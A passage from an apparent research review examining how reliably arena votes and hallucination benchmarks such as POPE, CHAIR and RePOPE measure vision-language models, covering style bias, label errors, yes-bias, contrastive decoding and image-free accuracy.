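Chou and colleagues found the same for images. The coefficient γ was 0.27 for length, 0.05 for bold text, and close to zero for lists and headers. If they scaled the differences as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would beat an equally good model 57% of the time overall and 61% on captions, where the length coefficient was 0.46.

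The pull of length also varied with how often voters marked both answers as bad:

| Type of request | Coefficient for length | Battles with both answers marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.46 | 11% |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 14% |
| Humor | 0.30 | 18% |
| Reading text | 0.25 | 21% |
| Coding | 0.20 | 29% |
| Homework | 0.19 | 31% |

Two other types, identifying things and reading diagrams, fit the pattern only loosely. Their coefficients were 0.17 and 0.20, and voters marked both answers bad in 22% to 26% of battles.

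Chou and colleagues suspect that most models now describe the main content of a picture correctly, so voters choose between captions by style. The same numbers would appear if voters did not check captions closely. A false detail in the fourth sentence of a caption is often easier to miss than a wrong answer to a homework problem.

### Was InternVL's caption ranking inflated?

InternVL2-26B, an open-weight model, shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. It ranked ninth overall in VisionArena and seventh for captions, but eleventh for homework and twelfth for identifying things. Its answers were also long, averaging 515 tokens on the 500 prompts of VisionArena-Bench, twice the average for GPT-4 Turbo. Style control lowered its rank in most categories, and Chou and colleagues concluded that its success with captions was largely due to style.

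The caption comparisons by Cheng, Song and colleagues complicate this conclusion. They told their graduate students to penalize hallucinations strictly and to ignore a caption's length and style. But if two captions were similar in quality, the students were to mark down one that was noticeably too long. InternVL2-26B still stood out among the open-weight models, and Cheng, Song and colleagues attributed this to its unusually large vision encoder. Its captions may have been both long and accurate.

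Even these careful raters often chose the longer caption. A rule that always picks the longer caption matched their verdicts, ties included, in 58.5% of comparisons, while a second rater matched them in 68.3%. A longer caption has room for more correct detail, so the raters may have been rewarding that detail. They may also have been swayed by length itself, despite their instructions.

### Does style control repair the votes?

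Defenders of arenas can reply that style control deals with the problem. It has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models with the same method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists other corrections. Arena removes votes by people whose voting patterns look arbitrary, and since September 2025 it has filtered out image-generation requests, which had ended up among the votes on image questions. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now adjusts for both effects in its vision ranking, which was still adding new models in October 2026.

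Each of these corrections relies on something that Arena can measure without knowing whether an answer is true. Suppose two models describe the same street in 200 words each, with the same formatting, and one mentions a parked bicycle that is not there. Their styles do not differ, so style control changes nothing, and if voters miss the error, the two models earn the same rating. If the invented bicycle makes the caption longer, style control discounts the extra length just as it would if the bicycle were real.

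Adding more features does not solve this. Chou and colleagues also counted the named people, places and things in each answer, and found that voters liked answers with more names, especially when they had asked the model to identify something, but the count includes wrong names. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended style control to the emotional tone of an answer in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but cautioned that a positive tone may itself correlate with quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had similarly noted that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is both longer and more likely to be right.

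*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) tested the adjustment on about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's arena for text models. The analysis used only the text that was on the screen when each person voted, and adjusted for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. The full adjustment moved 36 models by ten or more places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48.

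Adjusting the votes for style did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, which it should have done if style were mainly a bias. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, for the 38 models that appeared in both. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with the six other benchmarks they tried, although each of the differences could be due to chance. Since the adjustment changes the ranking a good deal without making it a better guide to ability, some of what it removes is probably quality.

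The effect of length in the French data supports the same conclusion. Among shorter answers, those one standard deviation longer than their rival had 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. This pattern would fit voters who want enough detail but don't care about getting more. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

How much style affects votes also depends on the task, so results for text may not carry over to images. Arena stopped using style control by default for its web-search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

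### Do voters notice false details?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether voters in an image arena notice hallucinations. Voters can check some claims against the picture on the screen, whereas someone reading a text answer has to look the facts up elsewhere. But many people ask about a picture because they cannot interpret it themselves. Someone who asks who painted a portrait, or what a sign in Korean means, may not be able to tell from the image that the answer is wrong.

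Research on text gives mixed evidence. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimated what affects people's choices between answers to research questions. Inconsistencies between an answer's citations and its reference list were associated with a win rate about ten points lower. People seem to penalize this flaw, but they can find it by reading the answer alone, whereas catching a false claim about an image requires comparing the claim with the image.

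Factual errors in text are harder to see. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a sample of 50 from conversations in which people had chosen between answers. Only 12 of the responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Users did not always notice them, and in two cases picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it hallucinated, and caught the error. Another dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is far too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that knowledge and prior beliefs both affect which errors a voter will penalize.

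Staff at Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled data and so competes with free public votes, reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That is hard to reconcile with the 68% to 72% agreement between users and experts in the two academic checks, unless Surge AI counted ties differently or chose unusual votes. Its figure is weak evidence about voters in general.

### Choosing which model to submit

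Even if every voter were careful, a company could influence its ranking by choosing which model to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Chatbot Arena of giving a few large companies an advantage through private testing. The companies could test many versions of a model at once under anonymous names and publish only the best result. One had tested 27 versions. The researchers, whose own experience of submitting models prompted the study, said Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon benefited most. They still grant that large-scale evaluation by users can be valuable if done right.

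Arena replied that its rules for such tests had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as it had room for. It also disputed the size of the advantage. By its own analysis, a company that tests 50 versions and collects 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and the gain disappears as new votes come in.

An 11-point gain is plausible from luck alone. On average, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will score about 2.25 standard errors too high. In the vision ranking of March 2026, models with about 3,000 votes had margins of error of 12 or 13 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is a little over 6 points, and the highest-scoring version would gain about 14 points. A gain of this size raises the chance of winning a vote by only about two percentage points, but the models' scores are so close that 11 extra points would have lifted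 the 15th model to 10th place. Since September 2025, when Arena has first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until enough votes arrive after the model's release.

New votes remove the luck, but if one of the 50 versions really is better at pleasing voters, they will confirm its lead. Arena considers this a benefit, because a benchmark is meant to find the best model. Whether Arena is right depends on whether the version won through accuracy or charm.

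Meta's Llama 4 made this problem public. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a statement from Arena that Meta had customized the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard to optimize for human preference. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, then added the publicly available version, released more than 2,000 of the disputed battles, and updated its policies. These steps help readers know which model they are looking at, but they don't show whether the customized version's answers contained more false claims, because nobody had checked them for accuracy.

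### Collecting votes and fact checks together

A better test would collect votes and independent fact checks on the same answers. The checkers would see the image but neither the votes nor the names of the models, and would mark every claim that the image does not support. The instructions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a study of hallucination in answers about images, offer a workable standard. Annotators highlight the fewest characters that someone would have to change to make the answer correct, and mark unrelated errors separately. The number of errors in each answer, h, could then join the style features in the rating formula:

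P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z + δ·(h_A − h_B)).

If δ is clearly negative, voters tend to punish errors, even when the answers are similar in style. If it is close to zero, models lose almost no votes for their errors.

An experiment could test whether a false detail causes a caption to lose votes. Researchers would take an accurate caption and make one detail false, keeping the length and formatting the same. Each voter would see one version, chosen at random, next to a caption by another model, because voters shown both versions would see at once where they differ. The drop in the caption's share of votes would measure the effect of the false detail. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 votes for each version, a small number for an arena with hundreds of thousands.

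After voting, people should also point out any mistakes they noticed. This would be a small addition to the arena run by Lu and colleagues, which already lets voters give reasons for their choices. It matters because a vote for a caption with a false detail doesn't show whether the voter noticed the error. If a caption mentions a bicycle that isn't in the image, a voter who noticed the mistake and still liked the caption better has expressed a preference that defenders of votes can reasonably count, but a voter who believed the bicycle was there might have chosen differently had they known.

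## The case that hallucination scores reflect answering habits, caption length and label errors

Skeptics point out that a model can earn a good hallucination score without relying much on the image, because it tends to answer no, writes short captions, or happens to match mistakes in the answer key. The most systematic evidence comes from the audit by Yan and colleagues, who ran 20 checkpoints (saved versions) of nine open-source models on six benchmarks, counting AMBER's questions and its image descriptions separately. One of the six, GAVIE, uses a language model to grade free-form answers, as MMHal-Bench does.

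The table shows how strongly each benchmark's scores correlated, across the models, with scores from a second run, scores from a reworded version, and human ratings.

| Benchmark | Format | Second run | Reworded version | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | Yes or no | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
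| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Free-form answers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free-form answers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

For the fourth measure, content validity, people accepted 84% of the POPE questions they checked and 90% of AMBER's.

POPE scores hardly predict how the same models do when the questions change form, even though running POPE twice gives almost the same scores. The correlation of 0.36 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 models. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, and even 0.7 would be low for two versions of one test.

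POPE's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings, but the raters judged the same answers to the same questions. They could disagree with POPE's scoring only if a label was wrong or a model added a false explanation to its yes or no. The correlation therefore shows that POPE scores these answers much as a person would, but it doesn't show whether models with good POPE scores hallucinate less in longer answers.

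### Yes-bias and no-bias

Yan and colleagues blame the low correlations of the yes-or-no tests on answering habits. A model with yes-bias tends to say yes whatever the question, and a model with no-bias tends to say no. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so accuracy and yes-rate together reveal how a model treats each half:

- yes to present objects = yes-rate + accuracy − 50%
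- yes to absent objects = yes-rate − accuracy + 50%

The next table applies these formulas to four models from the audit, assuming that every answer counted as either yes or no.

| Model | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8% | 88.3% | 93% | 84% |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8% | 20.2% | 25% | 15% |
| Otter | 66.1% | 75.9% | 92% | 60% |
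| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 32.5% | 62% | 3% |

The two versions of MiniGPT4 have the same accuracy, but one labels 84% of the absent objects as present and the other 15%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates objects.

Answering habits can also determine which model scores higher. On AMBER's questions, MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B beat MiniGPT4-Llama2 by 62.2% to 46.1%. After Yan and colleagues negated the questions, which swaps the correct answers, MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B lost by 39.8% to 53.8%. Both models answered yes about as often as before.

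Researchers don't fully understand where yes-bias comes from. *CAST* (2026) repeats the common explanation that developers fine-tune models mostly on instructions with positive answers. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) calls such explanations tentative and notes that the bias appears in many kinds of yes-or-no tasks.

### Was the reworded test fair?

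If a model handles negation correctly and answers consistently, its yes and no answers swap when the questions are negated. Otter's yes-rate should therefore have fallen from 75.9% to 24.1%. It rose to 80.4%, so Otter answered yes to both a question and its negation at least 56% of the time. Qwen-VL-7B's yes-rate should have risen from 32.5% to 67.5%, but it fell to 2.1%, and its accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 50%.

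Such contradictions may come from trouble with negation, which many models have, rather than from a fixed habit. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two possible answers, such as two authors' names, so a habit of saying yes could not affect the results. The accuracy of 20 models fell by 29.7 points on average. The best of them, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people answered 89% of a sample correctly. The study included versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two of the model families in the audit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models see too little negation in training, and found the word "not" in only 1.1% of LLaVA's fine-tuning conversations.

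A model that ignored the negation would give the same answer to both versions of a question. Otter's yes-rate fits that pattern fairly closely, but Qwen-VL-7B's does not. The negated wording seems to have given Qwen-VL-7B a much stronger bias toward "no" than it showed on the original questions. The correlation of 0.36 therefore reflects at least two problems, and a developer can't use it to determine how much answering habits distort an ordinary POPE score. The yes-rates on the original questions are clearer evidence of habit, since a model that answered every question correctly would say yes exactly half the time.

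The audit also made much milder wording changes for captions and free-form answers, with no negation, so the gap between POPE's 0.36 and MMHal-Bench's 0.88 is hard to interpret.

A fairer test would rephrase POPE's questions without negating them. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) did something similar with photographs that had led models to report absent objects. They asked about the objects in 11 ways, such as "Does this image contain...?" Two LLaVA-NeXT models said yes to about 80% of the questions on average, and the wording made only a modest difference. Wording mattered much more for PaliGemma, which said yes 72% of the time on average but only 31% of the time when the question resembled those in its training data.

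The audit's models are also very old, and newer ones show less extreme answering habits. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine models on 200 questions from each of POPE's three sets. All nine had an accuracy between 79.5% and 88.5%, and one of the newest, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered yes to 51.5% of the adversarial questions. The top six models were within three points of F1 of each other, a difference that could easily arise by chance among six equally good models on 600 questions. For current models, the effect of answering habits on the ranking may be a smaller problem than POPE's limited ability to tell the models apart.

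### When the scoring program misreads the answer

The scoring program itself can produce an apparent yes-bias. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) measured LLaVA-1.5-7B on its own before testing their method on it. The model scored better than the baselines they had planned to compare against, so they looked at how evaluation code decides what a model has answered.

Some programs use the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens instead of its written answer, and count the answer as yes if "yes" scores higher than "no". A model's vocabulary contains several versions of each word, with or without a capital letter or a leading space. One scoring rule compares the lower-case versions without a leading space, but in 9,000 answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B always wrote the capitalized versions with a leading space.

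On the adversarial set, the faulty rule turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers into "yes". The yes-rate rose from 45.2% to 76.0%, and F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that the model had a strong yes-bias.

Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report improvements on POPE for the same model. None states how it read the model's answers. The papers' adversarial baselines range from 73.5 to 82.1, and five report gains smaller than the 6.1 points that the scoring rule alone can produce. This doesn't show that any of the gains is false, because Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish whether any of the papers used the faulty rule. Differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the range of baselines. Jayakumar and Thilak ran a compressed version of the model themselves.

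Searching the written answer for a yes or no can also produce a wrong score. For InstructBLIP, one such search read the wrong part of the text and gave an F1 of 66.7, the same score a model would get by always answering yes. Reading the correct tokens gave an F1 between 82 and 88.

### Longer captions contain more invented objects

Captioning tests avoid yes-bias, but caption length creates another problem. Yan and colleagues asked models to "Describe the image." and then reworded the request as "Provide a description of the image." Although the meaning was the same, some models wrote captions of very different lengths. The table gives average word counts and per-object CHAIR scores on AMBER's images, where lower scores are better.

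| Model | Words, first prompt | CHAIR, first prompt | Words, second prompt | CHAIR, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 | 0.151 | 10 | 0.037 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 81 | 0.085 | 11 | 0.031 |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 | 0.109 | 23 | 0.044 |
| Otter | 47 | 0.102 | 63 | 0.128 |

InternLM-XComposer and Otter look about equally accurate with the first prompt. With the second, InternLM-XComposer's score improves by a factor of four because it writes less, so Otter appears to invent objects almost three times as often as InternLM-XComposer.

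Mentioning more objects doesn't by itself raise this per-object score, so the additional objects must be invented more often. Suppose a short caption mentions three objects, of which 3.7% are invented on average, and a long caption mentions the same three and nine more. For 15.1% of the long caption's objects to be invented, about 19% of the nine additional objects must be invented. That makes sense if models mention the obvious objects in a picture before the small or doubtful ones.

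CHAIR does measure something real here, since the longer captions contain more false objects and would mislead a reader more often. But when a developer uses it to compare models, a model can score better by saying less. A standard prompt doesn't solve this, because one model in the table wrote more than twice as much as another in response to the same first prompt.

Caption length also affects OpenCHAIR's ranking. When the prompt changed, three versions of InstructBLIP replaced three of the top five models. InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL's score fell from 0.525 to 0.261, which put it second. But length does not fully explain the scores. InternLM-XComposer's captions shrank from 64 words to 26, and its score fell only from 0.470 to 0.433.

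### How wrong labels changed the ranking

For RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein had two people check COCO's label for every POPE question and agree on the correct one. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels.

The wrong yes labels mostly involve similar or related objects. COCO labels a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite on someone's shoulder as an umbrella. A model that mistakes the parsley for broccoli therefore scores higher on that question than one that correctly answers no. The wrong no labels mostly involve things that are easy to miss, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

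RePOPE corrects POPE's wrong labels and drops its ambiguous questions. The counts below, averaged over POPE's three question sets, show how this affects the ranking of two models from the same family. A miss is a "no" about an object that is present, and a false alarm is a "yes" about one that is absent.

| Model | Labels | Misses | False alarms | F1 | Rank among 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | Original | 98 | 217 | 90.1% | 1 |
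| InternVL2.5-26B | Corrected | 12 | 215 | 91.3% | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Original | 254 | 64 | 88.7% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | Corrected | 78 | 60 | 94.1% | 2 |

With the original labels, the smaller model made 315 mistakes and the larger one 318. Correcting the labels reduced these counts to 227 and 138. The larger model says yes less readily, and most of its supposed misses were on questions whose labels were wrong or doubtful. The smaller model had gained points by saying yes to those questions.

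Across all 17 models, the published ranks before and after the correction have a Spearman correlation of almost zero. Small changes in score were enough to reorder the models because the top 12 were within 1.4 points of F1 before the correction. On the adversarial set, where the models differ more in how often they invent plausible objects, the correlation is about 0.7.

The rankings by precision and by recall remained roughly stable. InternVL2.5-26B still found more of the objects (higher recall), and InternVL2.5-78B was still right more often when it said yes (higher precision). Neuhaus and Hein note that these rankings mostly reflect how readily each model says yes. Label errors on the yes questions changed which of the two models F1 favored. Even with the original labels, a developer who mainly wants to avoid invented objects could have seen from precision that the larger model was the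 better choice.

An earlier correction supports the finding that POPE has many bad labels. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, fixed mistakes such as a plate labeled as a bowl. They also removed questions that even people found hard to answer, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. After these changes, GPT-4o's accuracy on the random set rose from 85.8% to 91.2%. For Gemini-Pro-Vision, the F1 improvement from their own method, in which models debate an answer, grew from 3.0 to 4.0 points, so bad labels can hide real progress as well as make false progress look real.

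### Why contrastive decoding seemed to reduce hallucination

Contrastive decoding shows what happens when researchers rely on such scores to develop new methods. It tries to reduce hallucination without retraining the model. In the version called visual contrastive decoding (VCD), the model processes the question twice, once with the original image and once after a program has added visual noise to it. It then scores each possible next word as

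new score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with noisy image,

where α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. The idea is that a model that can't see the image properly falls back on what usually goes together. Faced with a blurred desk, it might guess that there is a mouse. Subtracting the noisy scores should remove this guesswork and leave what the model actually sees.

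Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found instead that when noise kept LLaVA-1.5-7B from making out an object, the model tended to say the object wasn't there. It answered yes to 39.2% of the random COCO questions with clear images, but only 28.2% with noisy ones. Subtracting the noisy-image scores, which lean toward no, therefore pushes the final answer toward yes.

Whether this helps depends on the model's existing bias. The table compares VCD with ordinary decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring word, on two of POPE's question sets. One set uses images from GQA, a different photo collection. The last two columns follow from the first two by the formulas above.

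| Question set | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Ordinary | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Ordinary | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the COCO questions, VCD made the model claim to see absent objects almost four times as often as before. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, only because the model also missed fewer of the objects that were there, and a paper could present this gain as a reduction in hallucination. On the GQA questions, where the model already said yes too often, the same shift toward yes lowered accuracy.

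To show how little the gains meant, Yin and colleagues invented two sham methods that do nothing to improve how a model sees an image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the model gives yes and no similar probabilities. On the random COCO questions, the added sentence raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 86.7% to 90.2%, compared with 89.2% for VCD. With the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, the second method reached 89.6%, a point more than VCD.

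Part of the reported gains also came from a weak baseline. Many papers on contrastive decoding sample the model's answer at random according to its probabilities. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly gave "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone, so sampling would produce a wrong "yes" 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards unlikely words before sampling, which makes the most probable answer come up more often. On the "popular" GQA questions, this rule alone raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.6%, and the full VCD method raised it to 78.7%. On the "random" questions, the rule accounted for a little over half of VCD's gain. The rule is useful, but always taking the most probable answer gives the same benefit.

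Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested directly whether the correction depends on the image in a useful way. For each of 9,000 COCO questions, they computed LLaVA-1.5-7B's margin, the score for yes minus the score for no. The model says yes if the margin is above zero. Contrastive decoding changes each margin by a different amount, so they replaced all these amounts with one constant:

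answer yes if margin + b > 0.

Ordinary decoding (b = 0) had an accuracy of 85.49%. The best constant, b = 0.84, raised it to 86.86% by making the model answer yes whenever yes had at least a 30% probability relative to no, instead of 50%. All three contrastive methods tested did worse than this constant. The best reached 85.89%, and the other two, including VCD, each reached 85.04%.

Bendre and colleagues chose the constant on the same questions they used to test it, and studied only one model this way. Because they tuned a single number on 9,000 questions, this probably gave the constant little unfair advantage. They also ran a stricter comparison that needed no tuning, in which they replaced each method's corrections with the average of those corrections. Accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for the best method, and fell by 0.11 points for the third. For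 two of the three methods, then, adapting the correction to each image gave lower accuracy than applying the average to every image.

VCD's corrections help explain why. VCD pushed 96.5% of the model's wrong yes answers further toward yes, and it pushed correct yes answers in the same direction by almost the same amount.

VCD can be tested on captions, where a bias towards answering yes doesn't affect the score. Yin and colleagues found that 25.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained an invented object with VCD, compared with 21.6% with ordinary decoding. Bendre and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share was 28.8% with VCD and 22.8% with ordinary decoding. It was 31.2% with random sampling, so VCD would look like an improvement if that were the only comparison.

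Despite these results, a method that changes the yes-rate may still improve the model. CAST makes LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often. On the popular questions, CAST cut false alarms from 274 to 120 and raised misses from 140 to 223, so total mistakes fell from 414 to 343. That could be a real improvement, a better-placed threshold, or both. Comparing CAST with the unmodified model, adjusted by a constant to give the same yes-rate, would help separate these explanations.

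Even the direction of this model's bias varies between papers. The counts in CAST imply a yes-rate of 54.5% on the popular questions before any correction, while Yin and colleagues report 40.4%, and Jayakumar and Thilak 43.4% when they read the correct tokens. If all three used the COCO questions, CAST set out to correct a yes-bias in a model that the other two papers found to have a no-bias. An answering habit seems to depend on the prompt, settings and scoring program as well as the model.

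### What defenders can repair

Defenders of hallucination benchmarks can accept most of this evidence and still think the tests are worth fixing. The simplest repair is to correct the labels, as RePOPE does, so that models don't lose points for correct answers when the original labels are wrong. Corrected labels don't make the questions harder, though, and Neuhaus and Hein found that many models already answered more than 90% of both the yes and the no questions correctly.

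Reporting the yes-rate, as the original POPE paper did, shows whether a model tends to answer yes or no. For POPEv2, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports how many percentage points the yes-rate differs from 50%, and the share of questions about absent objects that a model correctly answers with no. The second number is closer to what people usually mean by hallucination. A balanced yes-rate alone proves little, because random guessing would also produce one. For methods that claim to reduce hallucination, Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many previously correct answers the method makes wrong.

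Scoring questions in pairs keeps a model from earning credit by always giving the same answer. The benchmark MME asks two questions about each image, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which proposes another contrastive decoding method, reports MME's ordinary accuracy and a stricter measure that requires both answers to be right. A model that always answers yes gets 50% on the first measure and zero on the second, where random guessing gets 25%. HallusionBench also scores pairs. According to *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), GPT-4V got 31.42% of them right, and every other model in the original tests got less than 16%. But label errors affect a larger share of pairs than of single questions. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, almost 10% of pairs contain at least one wrong label.

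POPE has become too easy, and one remedy is to use harder negatives, which are questions about absent objects that models are likely to report seeing. Augustin and colleagues built DASH to find them automatically. In one version, a language model writes 50 descriptions for each of 380 kinds of object, each describing a scene that might fool a vision-language model without containing the object. In the other, an image generator produces pictures for which the model answers yes but a separate object detector doesn't find the object. Both versions then search billions of web images for similar real photographs and keep those that fool the model but not the detector. Some of the resulting errors are hard to predict, such as PaliGemma reporting a leopard in photographs of beads.

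Augustin and colleagues built the benchmark DASH-B from images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had reported an object that two people confirmed was absent. They kept 1,341 of these images, covering 70 kinds of object, and added about as many that do contain the object. Three open-weight models not used to select the images correctly answered no for an average of 96% of the absent objects on POPE but only 49% on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini did so for 77% of those on DASH-B. The human check matters because labels can be wrong. When Augustin and colleagues examined 137 of PaliGemma's supposed false alarms on POPE, 25.5% of the images did contain the object and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

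DASH-B separates models that score similarly on POPE, but its scores don't estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because every negative image had already fooled two models. This selection may also be unfair to models that resemble those two. Developers can also train for DASH-B, as they can for any other test. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on other images from DASH raised its accuracy on DASH-B from 56.4% to 68.0%, while its accuracy on POPE fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%.

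None of these repairs addresses caption length. AMBER's Cover score helps by exposing omissions, but researchers could go further by asking each model for captions of several lengths and comparing the rates of invented objects at equal coverage. This would compare InstructBLIP's ten-word captions with other short captions, and its hundred-word captions with other long ones.

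## Whether a model can score well without seeing the image

A model can also score well by working out the answers from the questions alone. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, which many models can answer without a map. If a benchmark has many such questions, a high score is no evidence that the model bases its answers on the images. Researchers can check for this by running the benchmark again with the images removed.

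### How much accuracy models keep

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) with and without images. It used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical ones (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The prompts were identical in both conditions, so the models weren't told when an image was missing. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top.

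The researchers call this share the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 71%.

Lucky guesses account for some of that. With five options per question, random guessing gets 20% right, so a model that learned nothing from the text would still have a mirage score of 20 ÷ 61.5, or 33%. The effect is larger on yes-or-no questions, where a model with 70% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 71% if it flipped a coin without them. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies corrects for this and lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score on MicroVQA from 71% to 57%.

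The table shows corrected values for the nine results for which Asadi and colleagues published exact counts. The correction assumes five options per question on the medical benchmarks and four on MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
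| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

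Luck therefore explains only part of the result. Without images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep about half of their above-chance accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro keeps about a third or less. Gemini 3 Pro's counts also conflict with the study's claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, the model scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a different run than the headline results.

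### Background knowledge or patterns in the test

Some of the accuracy that remains without the image may be legitimate, because medical questions often include a description of the case, which a doctor would also use to rule out unlikely answers. But a model can also learn patterns that have nothing to do with medicine or vision, such as which option tends to be correct.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, developed a way to separate the two. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them with the answers, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part. Any improvement over the model's score before this training must come from patterns in the benchmark's text.

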